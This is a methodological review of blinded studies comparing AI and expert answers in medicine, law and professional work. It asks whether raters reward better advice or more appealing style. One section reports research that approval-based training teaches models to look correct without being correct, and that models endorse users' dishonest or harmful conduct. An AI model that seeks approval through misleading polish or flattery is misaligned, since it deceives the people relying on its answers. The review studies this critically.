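# Study designs for telling better AI answers from more appealing ones

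## What blinded comparisons found and why the result is ambiguous

In a blinded comparison of AI systems and human experts, raters judge answers without being told who or what wrote them. They read a question and an answer from each source, then choose the answer they think is better. A source's win rate is the share of choices that go to it. Since 2023, AI systems have won many blinded comparisons against physicians, and researchers have run similar tests in other fields, including one with law professors as the raters. There is much less agreement about what the wins mean. Raters may choose AI answers because the advice is better or because they like the way AI systems write, and an ordinary blinded comparison can produce the same result in either case.

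### Patient questions on Reddit

In the first weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues compared its answers with physicians' in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023). They drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check the credentials of those who reply as health professionals. Each exchange included a physician's answer. The researchers pasted the full text of each question into a fresh ChatGPT session and saved the reply. They removed giveaway phrases, such as a statement that the writer was an AI, and put the two answers in random order. Three members of a team of licensed health professionals then read each pair, which made 585 evaluations. Each evaluator picked the better response and scored both for quality of information and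 for empathy.

The evaluators preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of the evaluations. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers as good or very good in quality, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' answers. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The chatbot's answers were also much longer, averaging 211 words compared with 52 for the physicians.

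The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations behind today's, so the result doesn't measure current AI, but the objections to it are less dated. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, a set of comments for journalists from the day of publication, the Edinburgh computer scientist Mirella Lapata pointed out that without a control for length, it was impossible to tell whether the raters had judged style or content. Ayers and colleagues had partly checked the effect of length. The chatbot's win rate fell to 71.4% against the longer half of the physicians' answers and to 62.0% against the longest quarter.

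That is a large drop, but it is hard to interpret. The longest quarter of the physicians' answers started at about 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168, so many pairs were still far from equal in length. But physicians who write more usually also give more advice, so the gap may have narrowed because the longer answers were better rather than because of their length.

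A few of the exchanges that Ayers and colleagues printed suggest that evaluators did not choose the "better" answer on quality of information alone. One person had hit their head on a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer, yet on average they scored the physician's higher for quality of information (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5) and the chatbot's much higher for empathy. On a question about a lingering cough, two of the three evaluators preferred the physician's answer, although the chatbot's had the higher average on both scales. These are anecdotes, and three raters per question are too few to support a conclusion, but Ayers and colleagues had no firmer measure to compare with the preferences. They acknowledged that the evaluators, who were also coauthors, had not separately checked the answers for accuracy or invented facts, and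 that no patients had taken part.

### The pattern since 2023

Later results have mostly been in the same direction. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies published between 2023 and early 2025 and pooled the empathy ratings from four of them, none of which was the Reddit study. AI answers scored higher by a standardized mean difference of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). The average AI answer was therefore rated about one standard deviation above the average physician's answer, a large effect by the usual conventions.

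Richter and colleagues attach several warnings to the figure. None of the ten studies was a randomized trial. The reviewers did not use a formal tool for grading the risk of bias, and they had to estimate some of the variances needed for pooling. Journals may also have published favorable results more readily than unfavorable ones. The four studies disagreed by more than chance would explain (an I² of 73%, where zero means no such disagreement), and one of them, on inflammatory bowel disease, found practically no difference. All the exchanges were written and short-term. The pooled figure is about empathy, and the evidence on overall preference was thinner and more mixed. In a Chinese study of questions about autism, evaluators chose the physicians' answers 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9%, with a Chinese model taking the rest.

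In a larger review, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) found a similar result. AI received higher empathy ratings in 13 of 15 studies, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. The pooled difference was 0.87, which they translate into a 73% chance that a rater would find a given ChatGPT answer more empathetic than a practitioner's. The difference in the Reddit study alone was 1.91, more than twice the pooled value, so it is a poor guide to the typical difference. The two reviews are not independent confirmation, because the larger one includes three of the four studies that Richter and colleagues pooled.

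Howcroft and colleagues also found that the raters in all 15 studies were onlookers, people who judge an answer to somebody else's question. None was a recipient, the person whose own question or problem the answer addresses. Some studies used patients with the relevant disease as raters, but they were still reading replies to other people.

The closest repeat of the Reddit design is *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which 52 physicians, about half of them outside North America, ranked unlabeled answers to questions from the same forum. GPT-4 beat the Reddit physicians in 118 of 150 pairings, almost exactly the win rate of 2023. Brooks and colleagues suggest that the AI answers may have won because they were more fluent, better organized and better formatted. That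 may well be right, but the survey could not test it.

### Two routes from author to verdict

An answer's substance is what it claims, recommends and leaves out. Its style is its length, tone, layout, fluency and expressed confidence. The source of an answer affects both. A chatbot may mention a warning sign that a hurried volunteer skipped, and it also tends to write long, orderly and sympathetic paragraphs. Substance and style both affect approval, which here means any favorable verdict from a rater, whether a score or a choice between two answers. A win rate therefore reflects their combined effect.

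The two sets of answers in the Reddit material differed in substance as well as manner, so either could have affected how they were rated. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had eleven trained coders score each answer in 65 of the original pairs for 13 features. The coders did not know that AI had written any of the answers. The chatbot's answers contained more reassurance, more acknowledgment of the patient's feelings and more structure, and they seemed far less rushed. They also contained more biomedical information, but the coders did not check whether it was correct, so it may not have made the answers better.

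The win rate in the 2023 study cannot show whether the chatbot gave better advice or just more appealing answers. The chatbot would win 78.6% of comparisons if evaluators judged only the advice and its advice was better that often. It would win the same share if the advice was equally good on both sides and evaluators favored the longer, kinder answer, which was the chatbot's in 78.6% of cases. More raters or more questions would narrow the margin of error but would not show which explanation is correct.

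This difficulty is called confounding. A confounder is a difference between two sets of answers, other than the one under study, that could explain the raters' choice. Whether style is a confounder depends on the question. A company that asks only which answers its customers like can take the win rate at face value. For someone who asks which answers give better advice, style is a confounder because it varies with the source and affects the raters' choice by itself. Length is particularly hard to handle. It is part of style, but a longer answer also has room for more substance, and shortening it may remove content along with the padding.

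Scoring quality and empathy separately does not solve the problem, because a quality score is also a form of approval. Among the physicians' answers in the Reddit study, the two scores had a correlation of 0.59. This could mean that a warm tone made the information seem better, or that the physicians who took more care were both kinder and more thorough.

Effort is another possible confounder. The Reddit physicians were volunteers writing to strangers in public, and Ruben and colleagues caution that such replies are probably not a fair sample of how physicians write to their own patients. The result was very different in a German comparison where the human side had more time and a professional duty to answer. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions that clinicians had sent to a hospital's drug information service, where staff typically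 spend between half an hour and two hours on a reply and a senior physician approves it. Three blinded evaluators preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases, even though ChatGPT's answers were more than twice as long, with a median of 186 words against 77.

Length alone, then, is not enough to make raters prefer an answer. The evaluators found factual errors in 33% to 56% of the chatbot's answers, against 6% to 17% of the physicians', and a difference that large seems to have outweighed any appeal of the longer text. The study tested GPT-3.5 in German on specialist questions, so it does not show how current models would do. It is still evidence that raters can respond to substance when they are able to see it.

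In a small study, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) put AI and human answers into a similar layout, length and style of language, then gave them unlabeled to the five hospital physicians who had submitted the clinical questions. The AI answers had no advantage. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 for both sources, and the human answers scored slightly higher on reliability, clarity and new information. The uniform style may explain this result, but the study also differed from the Reddit one in that the raters had asked the questions themselves and the human answers came from researchers trained in literature reviews.

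### What blinding removes

Blinding prevents raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer from biasing their scores. A rater who trusts doctors or dislikes machines may score an answer higher or lower on seeing the author's name. Ruben and colleagues found that people gave higher scores to answers they believed a physician had written, whoever the true author was. Blinding does not remove the answer's style, which can affect the rating in two ways.

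A blinded answer may still reveal its author. Evaluators in the German study identified the chatbot's answers in 98.6% to 100% of cases without labels. James Davenport of the University of Bath, another of the Science Media Centre commentators, suspected the same of the Reddit study, where length and style "surely made it obvious in practice." This is hard to check because the evaluators there were not asked to guess who wrote each answer. Raters in other studies have been much worse at guessing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes one study in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from expert advice, and another in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic texts, where guessing would give about half. Researchers therefore need to test whether each blinded comparison is blind in practice, most simply by asking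 the raters who wrote each answer.

Raters can also favor a text for its style without knowing who wrote it. In an Australian survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 275 people compared two summaries of a medical consultation, one by GPT-4 and one by a clinician. Only 53.8% correctly identified the AI summary, but 70.9% said they would rather receive it. It was the favorite among both those who guessed right and those who guessed wrong. The survey used a single pair of summaries, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI summaries in general.

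Raters can also prefer AI answers that they recognize as AI. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons and still preferred it in 60.4%, though they answered both questions on the same screen, so one judgment may have influenced the other. Together, these results make it unlikely that the AI advantage depends on raters mistaking AI answers for human ones, but they don't show whether raters preferred the AI answers for their content or their style.

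### Approval as a training signal

The ambiguity matters more because developers use approval to train chatbots as well as to rank finished ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted approval. Nello Cristianini, also of Bath, said in 2023 that ratings like those in the Reddit study could easily become part of this process.

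Training a model on raters' approval reinforces whatever they approve of. This can include correct and useful advice, but also a confident tone or an extra paragraph of sympathy, whether or not the advice improves. Approval is therefore a surrogate measure, which is easy to collect and stands in for the quality of the answers. Blinded comparisons also measure raters' approval, so a win rate that rises from one model to the next may reflect better answers, a style learned in training, or both.

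Agreeing with users may please them without helping them. In July 2026 Quartz described work by the Stanford researcher Myra Cheng and colleagues, who tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' conduct 49% more often than people did, even when the users described something dishonest or harmful. Quartz suggested that raters in the empathy studies may have been rewarding the same tendency. That is a conjecture, and the studies are not well suited to test it because the raters were onlookers, so the chatbot was not agreeing with them. They may still have liked a reassuring tone.

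### Five designs that go beyond a win rate

Researchers have several ways to separate an answer's quality from its appeal, or to bypass approval altogether. They can measure adjudicated correctness by having experts check an answer's claims and rule on whether it is right, without saying which answer they like. They can match answers for length and tone, so that neither can explain any remaining preference. They can use known-answer cases, which are questions whose right answer was settled before the raters saw them, to test whether an appealing but wrong answer still wins. They can also use recipients as raters, since people with a stake in an answer may judge it differently from onlookers. The most demanding design follows people after they act on the advice and records outcomes such as health, learning or income.

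## Three explanations of the preference and what each predicts

There are three main explanations of why raters prefer AI answers. On the judgment view, blinded experts are the best available measure of quality in fields without an answer key, so their preference is evidence that AI shows better judgment. On the appeal view, raters reward length, polish, warmth and confidence, which a model trained on approval produces whether or not its answers are right. On the recipient view, style is part of the quality of advice, teaching and comfort, and an answer should be judged by what it does for the person who receives it.

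### The judgment view

The judgment view is most persuasive in fields like law. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether AI answers meet the "latent professional standards that experts themselves endorse." In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, they had contracts professors compare unlabeled answers by AI and by their peers, and the professors chose the AI's about three times in four. Marking the answers right or wrong would have missed much of what matters because, as coauthor Sarath Sanga said in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, "Two opposing arguments can both be good." Law professors have the same problem when they grade students, so they judge how well a student argues, whichever side the student takes.

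The professors judged which answer they would rather give to a student, not which one they liked, and they could flag any answer as harmful to learning. Teachers make such decisions all the time, using their knowledge of the subject. The professors also agreed with one another more often than a shared preference for AI would explain, which Salinas and colleagues take as a sign that they were applying a common standard.

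The usual alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric gives credit only for what its author thought of in advance, and experts often recognize good work without being able to list what makes it good. Julian Nyarko, who worked on the law professor study, said in Stanford Law School's interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that it is hard to write a rubric for creativity but much easier to say which of two paintings is more creative. He and others tested this on legal work in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and found that lawyers' choices between pairs of documents recovered a built-in ranking of quality much better than their rubric scores did. *JudgmentBench* also points out that no neutral standard exists for comparing the two methods, because "each methodology is itself a definition of quality." Someone who thinks the experts preferred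 the worse answers therefore needs to propose a better way to judge quality.

There are also reasons to expect good judgment from AI. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff called AI's moral reasoning "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human," because a person can learn from only so many books and experiences. Nyarko's more modest explanation of the law result is that the AI answers were often more complete, covering edge cases and exceptions that the professors left out.

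OpenAI relies on the same kind of evidence beyond law. Its paper *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used blinded comparisons by professionals as the main measure of how well AI does the work of 44 occupations.

### The appeal view

The best argument for the appeal view is that developers train chatbots on approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that thorough checking is too expensive to do at scale, so developers rely on quick judgments from people, who often miss subtle errors when they are short of time. The model that learns to predict those judgments misses the same kinds of errors.

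Wen and colleagues call the result a gap between "what is correct and what looks correct to humans." This gap can arise without anyone intending it, even if the chatbot is wrong no more often than a person. In their experiments with small models, training on approval increased approval but barely improved correctness.

Other researchers have found that raters respond to such features. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people preferred more assertive answers and gave too little weight to factual errors in their overall preferences. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature studied. A published reply to a study of moral reasoning makes the argument in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025).

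The appeal view is most plausible when raters are hurried or know little about the subject. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American to trusting "crowd workers casually evaluating a situation" over an ethicist who had thought about it at length. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three to ten minutes per answer, whereas the professionals in OpenAI's study spent more than an hour, on average, on each comparison. The appeal view can explain the professionals' choices only if style also sways people who know the subject and take their time.

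That claim is plausible. Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School coauthored a study that found GPT-4's ethical advice about as valuable as a newspaper columnist's. He told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. Agreement among experts does not rule this out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that raters who agree may have converged on "surface cues" that have little to do with quality. Lawyers learn to write in similar ways, so they may share a taste in prose as well as a standard of reasoning.

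### The recipient view

On both of these views, substance is the thing to measure, but there is a long-standing case in medicine for including more. *What matters to you?*, a study of Norwegian cancer patients, summarizes the ideas of the health care researcher Avedis Donabedian, who distinguished the technical side of care (diagnosis and treatment) from the interpersonal side. He argued that the interpersonal side affects the technical one, partly because patients give information through their exchanges with the doctor. A kind reply that leads someone to mention another symptom may therefore produce a better diagnosis.

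How much style matters depends on what the answer is for. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes AI that assists with care from AI that provides it. An assistant needs to be sensitive enough for people to feel comfortable using it. In therapy or the long-term treatment of chronic illness, the patient has to feel "truly cared for," which correlates with better health. But patients may feel better about their care because they are doing well, so the correlation does not show that warmth improves health.

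People who hold this view have little reason to trust an onlooker's rating, whether it favors AI or not. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues are hopeful about AI's ability to comfort people, but their paper *In praise of empathic AI* treats third-party ratings as only a first step and calls for "a recipient-first approach." They warn that "highly proficient expressions of empathy could still leave receivers cold." One possible reason is that people feel cared for when somebody has chosen to make an effort for them, and a chatbot that comforts everyone equally may not give that impression. An onlooker can't tell from the wording whether the recipient feels cared for.

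In teaching, too, an answer can be accurate, complete and clear and still leave the student without the practice in thinking they needed. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that they measured which answers professors would give students, not what students would learn, and they recommend randomized trials in real courses.

The recipient view has its own problem, because feeling helped is different from being helped. When someone wants comfort after a bad day, feeling understood may be most of the benefit. But Inzlicht and colleagues also worry that unconditional sympathy could encourage selfish or harmful behavior, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports researchers' concern that always-agreeable support could weaken human connection if it replaces real relationships. A recipient's approval comes from the right person, but it can't replace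 evidence about how that person fares.

### How the views can be partly right together

The judgment view is that AI answers are better in substance and that raters choose them for that reason. Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a head injury which symptoms need urgent care, while a physician's shorter reply leaves them out. The chatbot's advice is better, but a rater might choose it for its sympathetic opening without noticing the list of symptoms.

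Substance and style can also contribute to the same choice. A 75% win rate means odds of three to one in the AI's favor. In a simple model where substance and style each multiply the odds, better substance might give odds of two to one and style might raise them by half. The AI would then win 67% of comparisons if the two sides were equal in style. If style instead accounted for the full three to one, the AI would win only 50% with style equal. An ordinary blinded comparison would show 75% in both cases, so it is more useful to ask how much of the preference each explanation accounts for than which one is true.

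The existing studies suggest a mixture of explanations. Salinas and colleagues found that measurable features of the text, such as length and structure, predicted only part of the AI's lead. The rest may be substance, but it could also include aspects of style that they did not measure. Patwardhan and colleagues report that graders in OpenAI's comparisons often considered structure, format and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so the two models won comparisons in different ways.

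Style was sometimes part of the quality of the work there. Making a slide deck includes laying it out well, so a messy deck is worse work for the client. The same may be true of an answer with clear steps, if the steps make the advice easier to follow. The appeal and recipient views are both compatible with raters choosing an answer for its style, but they can differ on whether that choice was a mistake.

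### What each view predicts

The table lists what each view predicts in its pure form. Bold cells in the same row show where two views predict the same result, so that result does not distinguish them.

| What researchers do | Judgment view | Appeal view | Recipient view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match answers for length and tone | AI answers keep most of their lead | **AI answers lose much of their lead** | **AI answers lose much of their lead** |
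| Adjudicate correctness | When only one answer in a pair is right, raters usually choose it | Raters choose the more appealing answer, right or wrong | No clear prediction, because correctness is only part of quality |
| Plant errors | Approval drops sharply | Approval hardly changes | No clear prediction, because the harm comes when someone acts on the error |
| Replace onlookers with recipients | **AI answers keep their lead** | **AI answers keep their lead** | The lead may shrink or reverse |
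| Follow outcomes | **People given AI answers fare better** | People given AI answers fare no better, and perhaps worse | **People given AI answers fare better, if the style suits them** |

Matching is more informative if the AI's lead survives, because a lead that remains after careful matching is hard to explain by length or tone. If the lead disappears, style may have misled the raters, or matching may have removed something recipients would have valued. This result might not even count against the judgment view, because matching can also remove substance, such as the exceptions that the AI covered in law. *Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of preference judgments, gives the same caution about its own attempt to remove the influence of style.

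Adjudicated correctness can show whether AI answers are better, but not why raters chose them. If the AI's answers are both more accurate and more polished, raters who care only about polish will still choose the accurate ones most of the time. To learn why raters prefer an answer, a study needs pairs in which the more appealing answer is wrong. Supporters of the judgment view can also fairly say that correctness covers only part of a field like law. An expert can check what a court held, but whether the rule is a good one may have several defensible answers.

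Researchers can create the informative pairs by planting errors. If they change one fact and keep the length, tone and layout the same, any drop in approval must come from the change in substance. This is the most direct way to test the judgment view against the appeal view, provided the errors resemble those that chatbots make. An absurd dosage would be too easy to catch, and a trivial slip might deserve no penalty. The test is less useful for assessing the recipient view, because a patient who misses a planted error may be just as satisfied as before and is worse off only after following the advice.

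When the recipients of the advice are the raters, the judgment and appeal views both predict that they will prefer the AI's answers. Good advice should still be good when the person who asked for it reads it, as the judgment view expects, and sympathy may be even more attractive to the person it is meant for, as the appeal view expects. Another AI win would therefore not help decide between the two views. A loss would be more interesting, but only if nothing else had changed, and other things did change in the study by Ben Shitrit and colleagues.

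Outcomes are the best test of the appeal view, because that view alone gives no reason to expect people to benefit from the answers raters prefer. If people do benefit, the cause could be better advice or a style that helped them understand and follow it. To find out which, researchers would have to give some recipients the same advice in a plainer style.

Some outcomes are also poor measures of quality. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can lose because of bad facts or an unsympathetic judge, and a weak one can win when the law favors its side. Randomly assigning AI or human help would spread the hard cases evenly between the two groups, but luck would still affect the outcomes. A trial might therefore need very many cases to detect a real difference in the quality of the work.

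## Whether agreement among blinded experts is evidence of quality

The judgment view depends on experts recognizing the same quality in an answer when a field has no answer key. Salinas and colleagues therefore base much of their argument on agreement among the judges in the law professor study, a May 2026 working paper.

### How the law professor study worked

The 16 professors came from 14 American law schools and all taught contracts from the same casebook. Each submitted eight questions of the kind first-year students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Ten were about a particular case or code provision, ten were requests to explain a legal doctrine, ten were hypotheticals that applied the law to new facts, and ten were policy questions about the reasons behind a rule, such as why contract law disfavors punitive damages. In one hypothetical, somebody promises $10,000 to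 the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I revoke" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there.

Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had submitted. Two Google systems answered all 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked without outside materials, while NotebookLM could draw on the casebook. The researchers prompted both systems to answer as a professor would in office hours, without bullet points or filler, and set a target of 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, with up to 155 if the question needed it. They took this range from sample answers that the professors had submitted with their own questions.

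Finally, the professors, acting as judges, saw two unlabeled answers side by side, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give to a student who asked the question. The instructions mentioned clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but told them to go with their overall judgment. The judges could not declare a tie. In all they made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two AI systems.

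The AI systems won an average of 75.33% of their comparisons with the professors (75.92% for Gemini and 74.75% for NotebookLM). Each of the 16 judges chose the AI at least 56% of the time, and its lead was about the same for all four types of question. The professors' results varied much more. One professor's answers won 51.15% of their comparisons with the AI and another's won 2.96%, so the AI clearly beat the average professor but not the best one.

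The judges flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of the professors' answers as likely to hinder a student's learning. The rates for individual professors ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%. These flags provide information that the win rate doesn't, because a judge could flag both answers in a pair or neither, but always had to pick a winner. But they are still the judges' impressions. The professors who wrote the questions had labeled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, so experts could have checked many of the replies for correctness, but the researchers chose to measure preference instead.

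Two details of the procedure affect what can be concluded from the win rate. In a trial run, judges took an average of 45 seconds per comparison, far less than the professionals in OpenAI's GDPval study. The law answers were short and the same ones came up repeatedly, so 45 seconds may be enough for a considered reaction, but it leaves no time to look anything up. Judges also couldn't declare a tie, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one, and a 75% win rate doesn't measure how much better the professors thought the AI's answers were.

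### Which features went with winning

To test whether the AI won on style, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer: length, structure, nuance of reasoning, references to legal authority, confidence of tone, clarity and support for the learner. They then used the differences in these features between the two answers in a pair to predict which one the judge would choose.

Length was the only feature associated with winning. With the other features equal, an answer one standard deviation longer (on a logarithmic scale) had nearly twice the odds of being the judge's choice. Limiting the AI's answers to a target length range evidently did not remove this influence. The researchers based the range on the professors' sample answers, not on the answers the AI competed against.

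Professors tended to prefer answers that scored lower on clarity and on support for the learner. The clarity score came from a standard readability formula that rewards short words and sentences, and the support score counted question marks and phrases that guide a learner through the material. This result counts against a simple version of the appeal view, in which judges prefer easy, encouraging prose. Denser answers may have won because they contained more law, or only because they sounded more like a lawyer. The other four features made no clear difference. For structure, this may be because the prompts ruled out bullet points and the researchers standardized the formatting, which left less variation to detect.

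Salinas and colleagues also sorted the comparisons into ten groups by the AI win rate that the seven features predicted. The AI generally won more often than predicted, and the gap was widest in the group where the features favored it least. The researchers conclude that the content of the answers probably accounts for part of the preference. This is reasonable, but the features were counts and formulas based on words and sentence patterns. They would not capture a well-chosen example, which is clearly substance, or a smooth transition between two points, which may be only style.

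### How much agreement to expect by chance

Sarath Sanga told Stanford Law School that the study showed AI could meet the standard lawyers use to evaluate each other's arguments. The win rate cannot establish this, because the 16 professors might each favor the AI for reasons of their own. Salinas and colleagues therefore checked how often two professors who saw the same pair of answers made the same choice, using only pairs with one answer from Gemini and one from a professor.

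Judges who favor the same source will inevitably agree some of the time. Suppose two judges each pick the AI's answer over the human's 75% of the time, and their choices are otherwise independent. Both pick the AI in 56.25% of cases (0.75 × 0.75) and the human in 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25), so they agree 62.5% of the time without sharing any view about which particular answers are good.

Salinas and colleagues compared the observed agreement with a lower figure. If *p* is the share of judges who chose the AI, their minimum is |1 − 2*p*|, which is 0.50 when *p* is 0.75. Two judges would agree this rarely only if they never both picked the human answer in the same comparison. Independent judges would sometimes both pick it by chance, so the minimum is too low to represent judges who follow their private tastes.

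A more serious problem is that the supplement applies the formula separately to each pair of answers. If four professors judge the same pair, there are six ways to pick two of them, and so six chances for two professors to agree.

- If all four choose the AI, observed agreement is 1 and so is the minimum.
- If three choose the AI, observed agreement is 0.5 and so is the minimum.
- If they split two against two, observed agreement is 0.33 and the minimum is 0.

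With four judges, then, agreement exceeds the minimum only when they are evenly divided. For any number of judges, the excess is twice the chance that two judges picked at random both sided with the minority, so agreement cannot fall below the minimum. Agreement above the minimum is therefore not evidence that the judges share a standard.

It is fairer to compare the judges' agreement with the rate expected if they had chosen independently, which the table estimates from Gemini's win rates. The paper's text gives exact win rates only for the two question types with the lowest and highest rates, so the table gives a range for the other two.

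| Type of question | Gemini's win rate | Agreement if judges chose independently | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheticals | 74.2% | 0.62 | about 0.65 |
| Doctrine | 74.2% to 77.2% | 0.62 to 0.65 | about 0.65 |
| Case or code | 77.2% | 0.65 | about 0.68 |
| Policy | 74.2% to 77.2% | 0.62 to 0.65 | about 0.77 |

These estimates are rough, partly because the agreement figures cover only pairs of answers that at least two professors judged. For three of the four question types, agreement was at most about three points higher than independent judges would produce, which could be chance with ten questions of each type. For policy questions, agreement was 12 to 15 points above the independent rate, so the professors seem to have had something in common beyond a general preference for the AI.

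The study also found that a judge was more likely to choose a professor's answer over the AI's if the other judges had rated that answer well. This suggests that the professors who judged the answers had some shared sense of which human answers were strong.

Salinas and colleagues also considered whether the AI's answers had flaws that only the best professors would notice. They compared judges whose own answers had won often with judges whose answers had won rarely, and found no clear difference in how the two groups chose. This is weak evidence against the idea, because there were only 16 judges and each judge's ability was measured by the approval of the other 15. A professor with better judgment than the rest could easily have scored badly.

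### Shared standards and shared tastes

Agreement beyond chance shows that the professors were responding to the same features of the answers, but not what those features were. Judges who ignored the law and cared only about length could also agree beyond chance. Suppose the AI's answer is much longer in half of the pairs, where each judge picks it 90% of the time, and only slightly longer in the other half, where each judge picks it 60% of the time. The AI would win 75% of comparisons overall, and any two judges would agree 67% of the time. That is 4.5 points above the rate expected if their choices were independent, a larger margin than the law professors had on three of the four types of question.

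Anthropologists face a version of this problem when they know neither the right answers to their interview questions nor how much each informant knows. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) sets out a mathematical model that estimates both from the pattern of agreement among informants. The model assumes that informants answer independently apart from what they know in common, since it can't distinguish a mistake that everyone has learned from knowledge. In this work, a "correct" answer is the one the community shares. Researchers have used the approach to study folk beliefs about what causes diseases, where a strong consensus shows what people in a community believe about an illness, whether or not the belief is true.

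The 16 law professors all used the same casebook, and 15 had tenure. Six (38%) taught at one of the 14 highest-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of all 60 professors invited. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that the standard they measured is this group's and may not hold for law teachers in general. Different groups can each have their own consensus, as expert and lay readers of fiction sometimes do.

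Agreement was highest on policy questions. Only one of the ten had the "clear answer" label, compared with 23 of the other 30 questions. If the judges had mainly been spotting legal errors, one might expect the most agreement on questions where an answer can be plainly wrong. The agreement could still reflect quality. Both answers to an easy question are often right, which leaves the judges little to agree about, while policy answers may differ more in how many considerations they weigh and how well, and professors may share a standard for that. But an answer that weighs more considerations is usually longer too, so a shared preference for length might also have the most effect on policy questions.

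Adding more judges, especially machines, would not resolve this. Salinas and colleagues gave the same task to Llama-4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, and it agreed with the majority of the professors about as often as the most typical professor did. They then used it to judge 42,652 comparisons involving nine more AI systems. It ranked every AI system above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. This is an inexpensive way to predict what the professors would choose, and it suggests that their preference for AI answers extends to newer models. It is weak evidence that their choices were right, because language models acting as judges are known to favor longer answers, and the answers the professors preferred also tended to be longer.

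Even a consensus based on substance may be an incomplete measure of quality. *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, a commentary on the study, points out that law depends on disagreement and that some of the best teaching happens when a professor rejects the usual framing of a question. Such an answer may delight a few judges and annoy the rest. A test that counts votes favors a careful statement of the mainstream view, so the commentary raises the concern that AI could make legal teaching more uniform. The objection is weaker for a confused first-year student, who may need the mainstream view first.

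### The effort behind the human answers

The professors' answers were also not their best work, because the instructions asked them to spend no more than three minutes on each one and to avoid research or long thought. These limits were deliberate, since the study was about office hours, where professors answer on the spot. But the unequal effort still confounds any test of whether AI has better legal judgment than professors. A professor with an hour to research the answer might have included the same exceptions as the AI.

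Salinas and colleagues checked whether unfamiliar questions had put the professors at a disadvantage. Professors could mark an answer if they didn't teach the subject or had needed to look something up, and they marked 14 of 153. Excluding those answers hardly changed the win rates. Access to sources doesn't explain the AI's lead either, because Gemini had no casebook and still did better than NotebookLM, which had one. But neither check accounts for haste, which affected all the professors' answers.

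Evaluators in other fields treat this as a common risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, warns that people may score artificially low if they lack time, tools or incentives. It asks evaluators to report, at a minimum, how much time participants had and what resources they could use. The law professor study reports both, so readers can at least see the size of the handicap.

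*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, uses a more demanding human baseline. Its organizers recruited 24 people with research experience related to their tasks and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, with the same time and computing budgets as the AI, and the best attempt became the human score. This compares the AI with the best of two or more specialists rather than a typical one. The law study's headline result would also have been different with this baseline, because its best professor did about as well as the AI.

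OpenAI's GDPval study also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that beat the law professors about three times in four. This time it was compared with professionals on tasks that take an experienced person seven hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Gemini won or tied less often than the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, which did so 47.6% of the time. The difference in human effort may be part of the reason, but the work also differed. Many tasks called for files such as spreadsheets and slides, and Gemini often used the wrong format or failed to provide a promised file.

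But file handling can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) notes that the AI models had their lowest win rates on plain-text tasks, at 14% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 22% for GPT-5. The law answers were also plain text. The occupations and tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that AI models from the same summer could lose heavily to professionals who took their time over a piece of writing.

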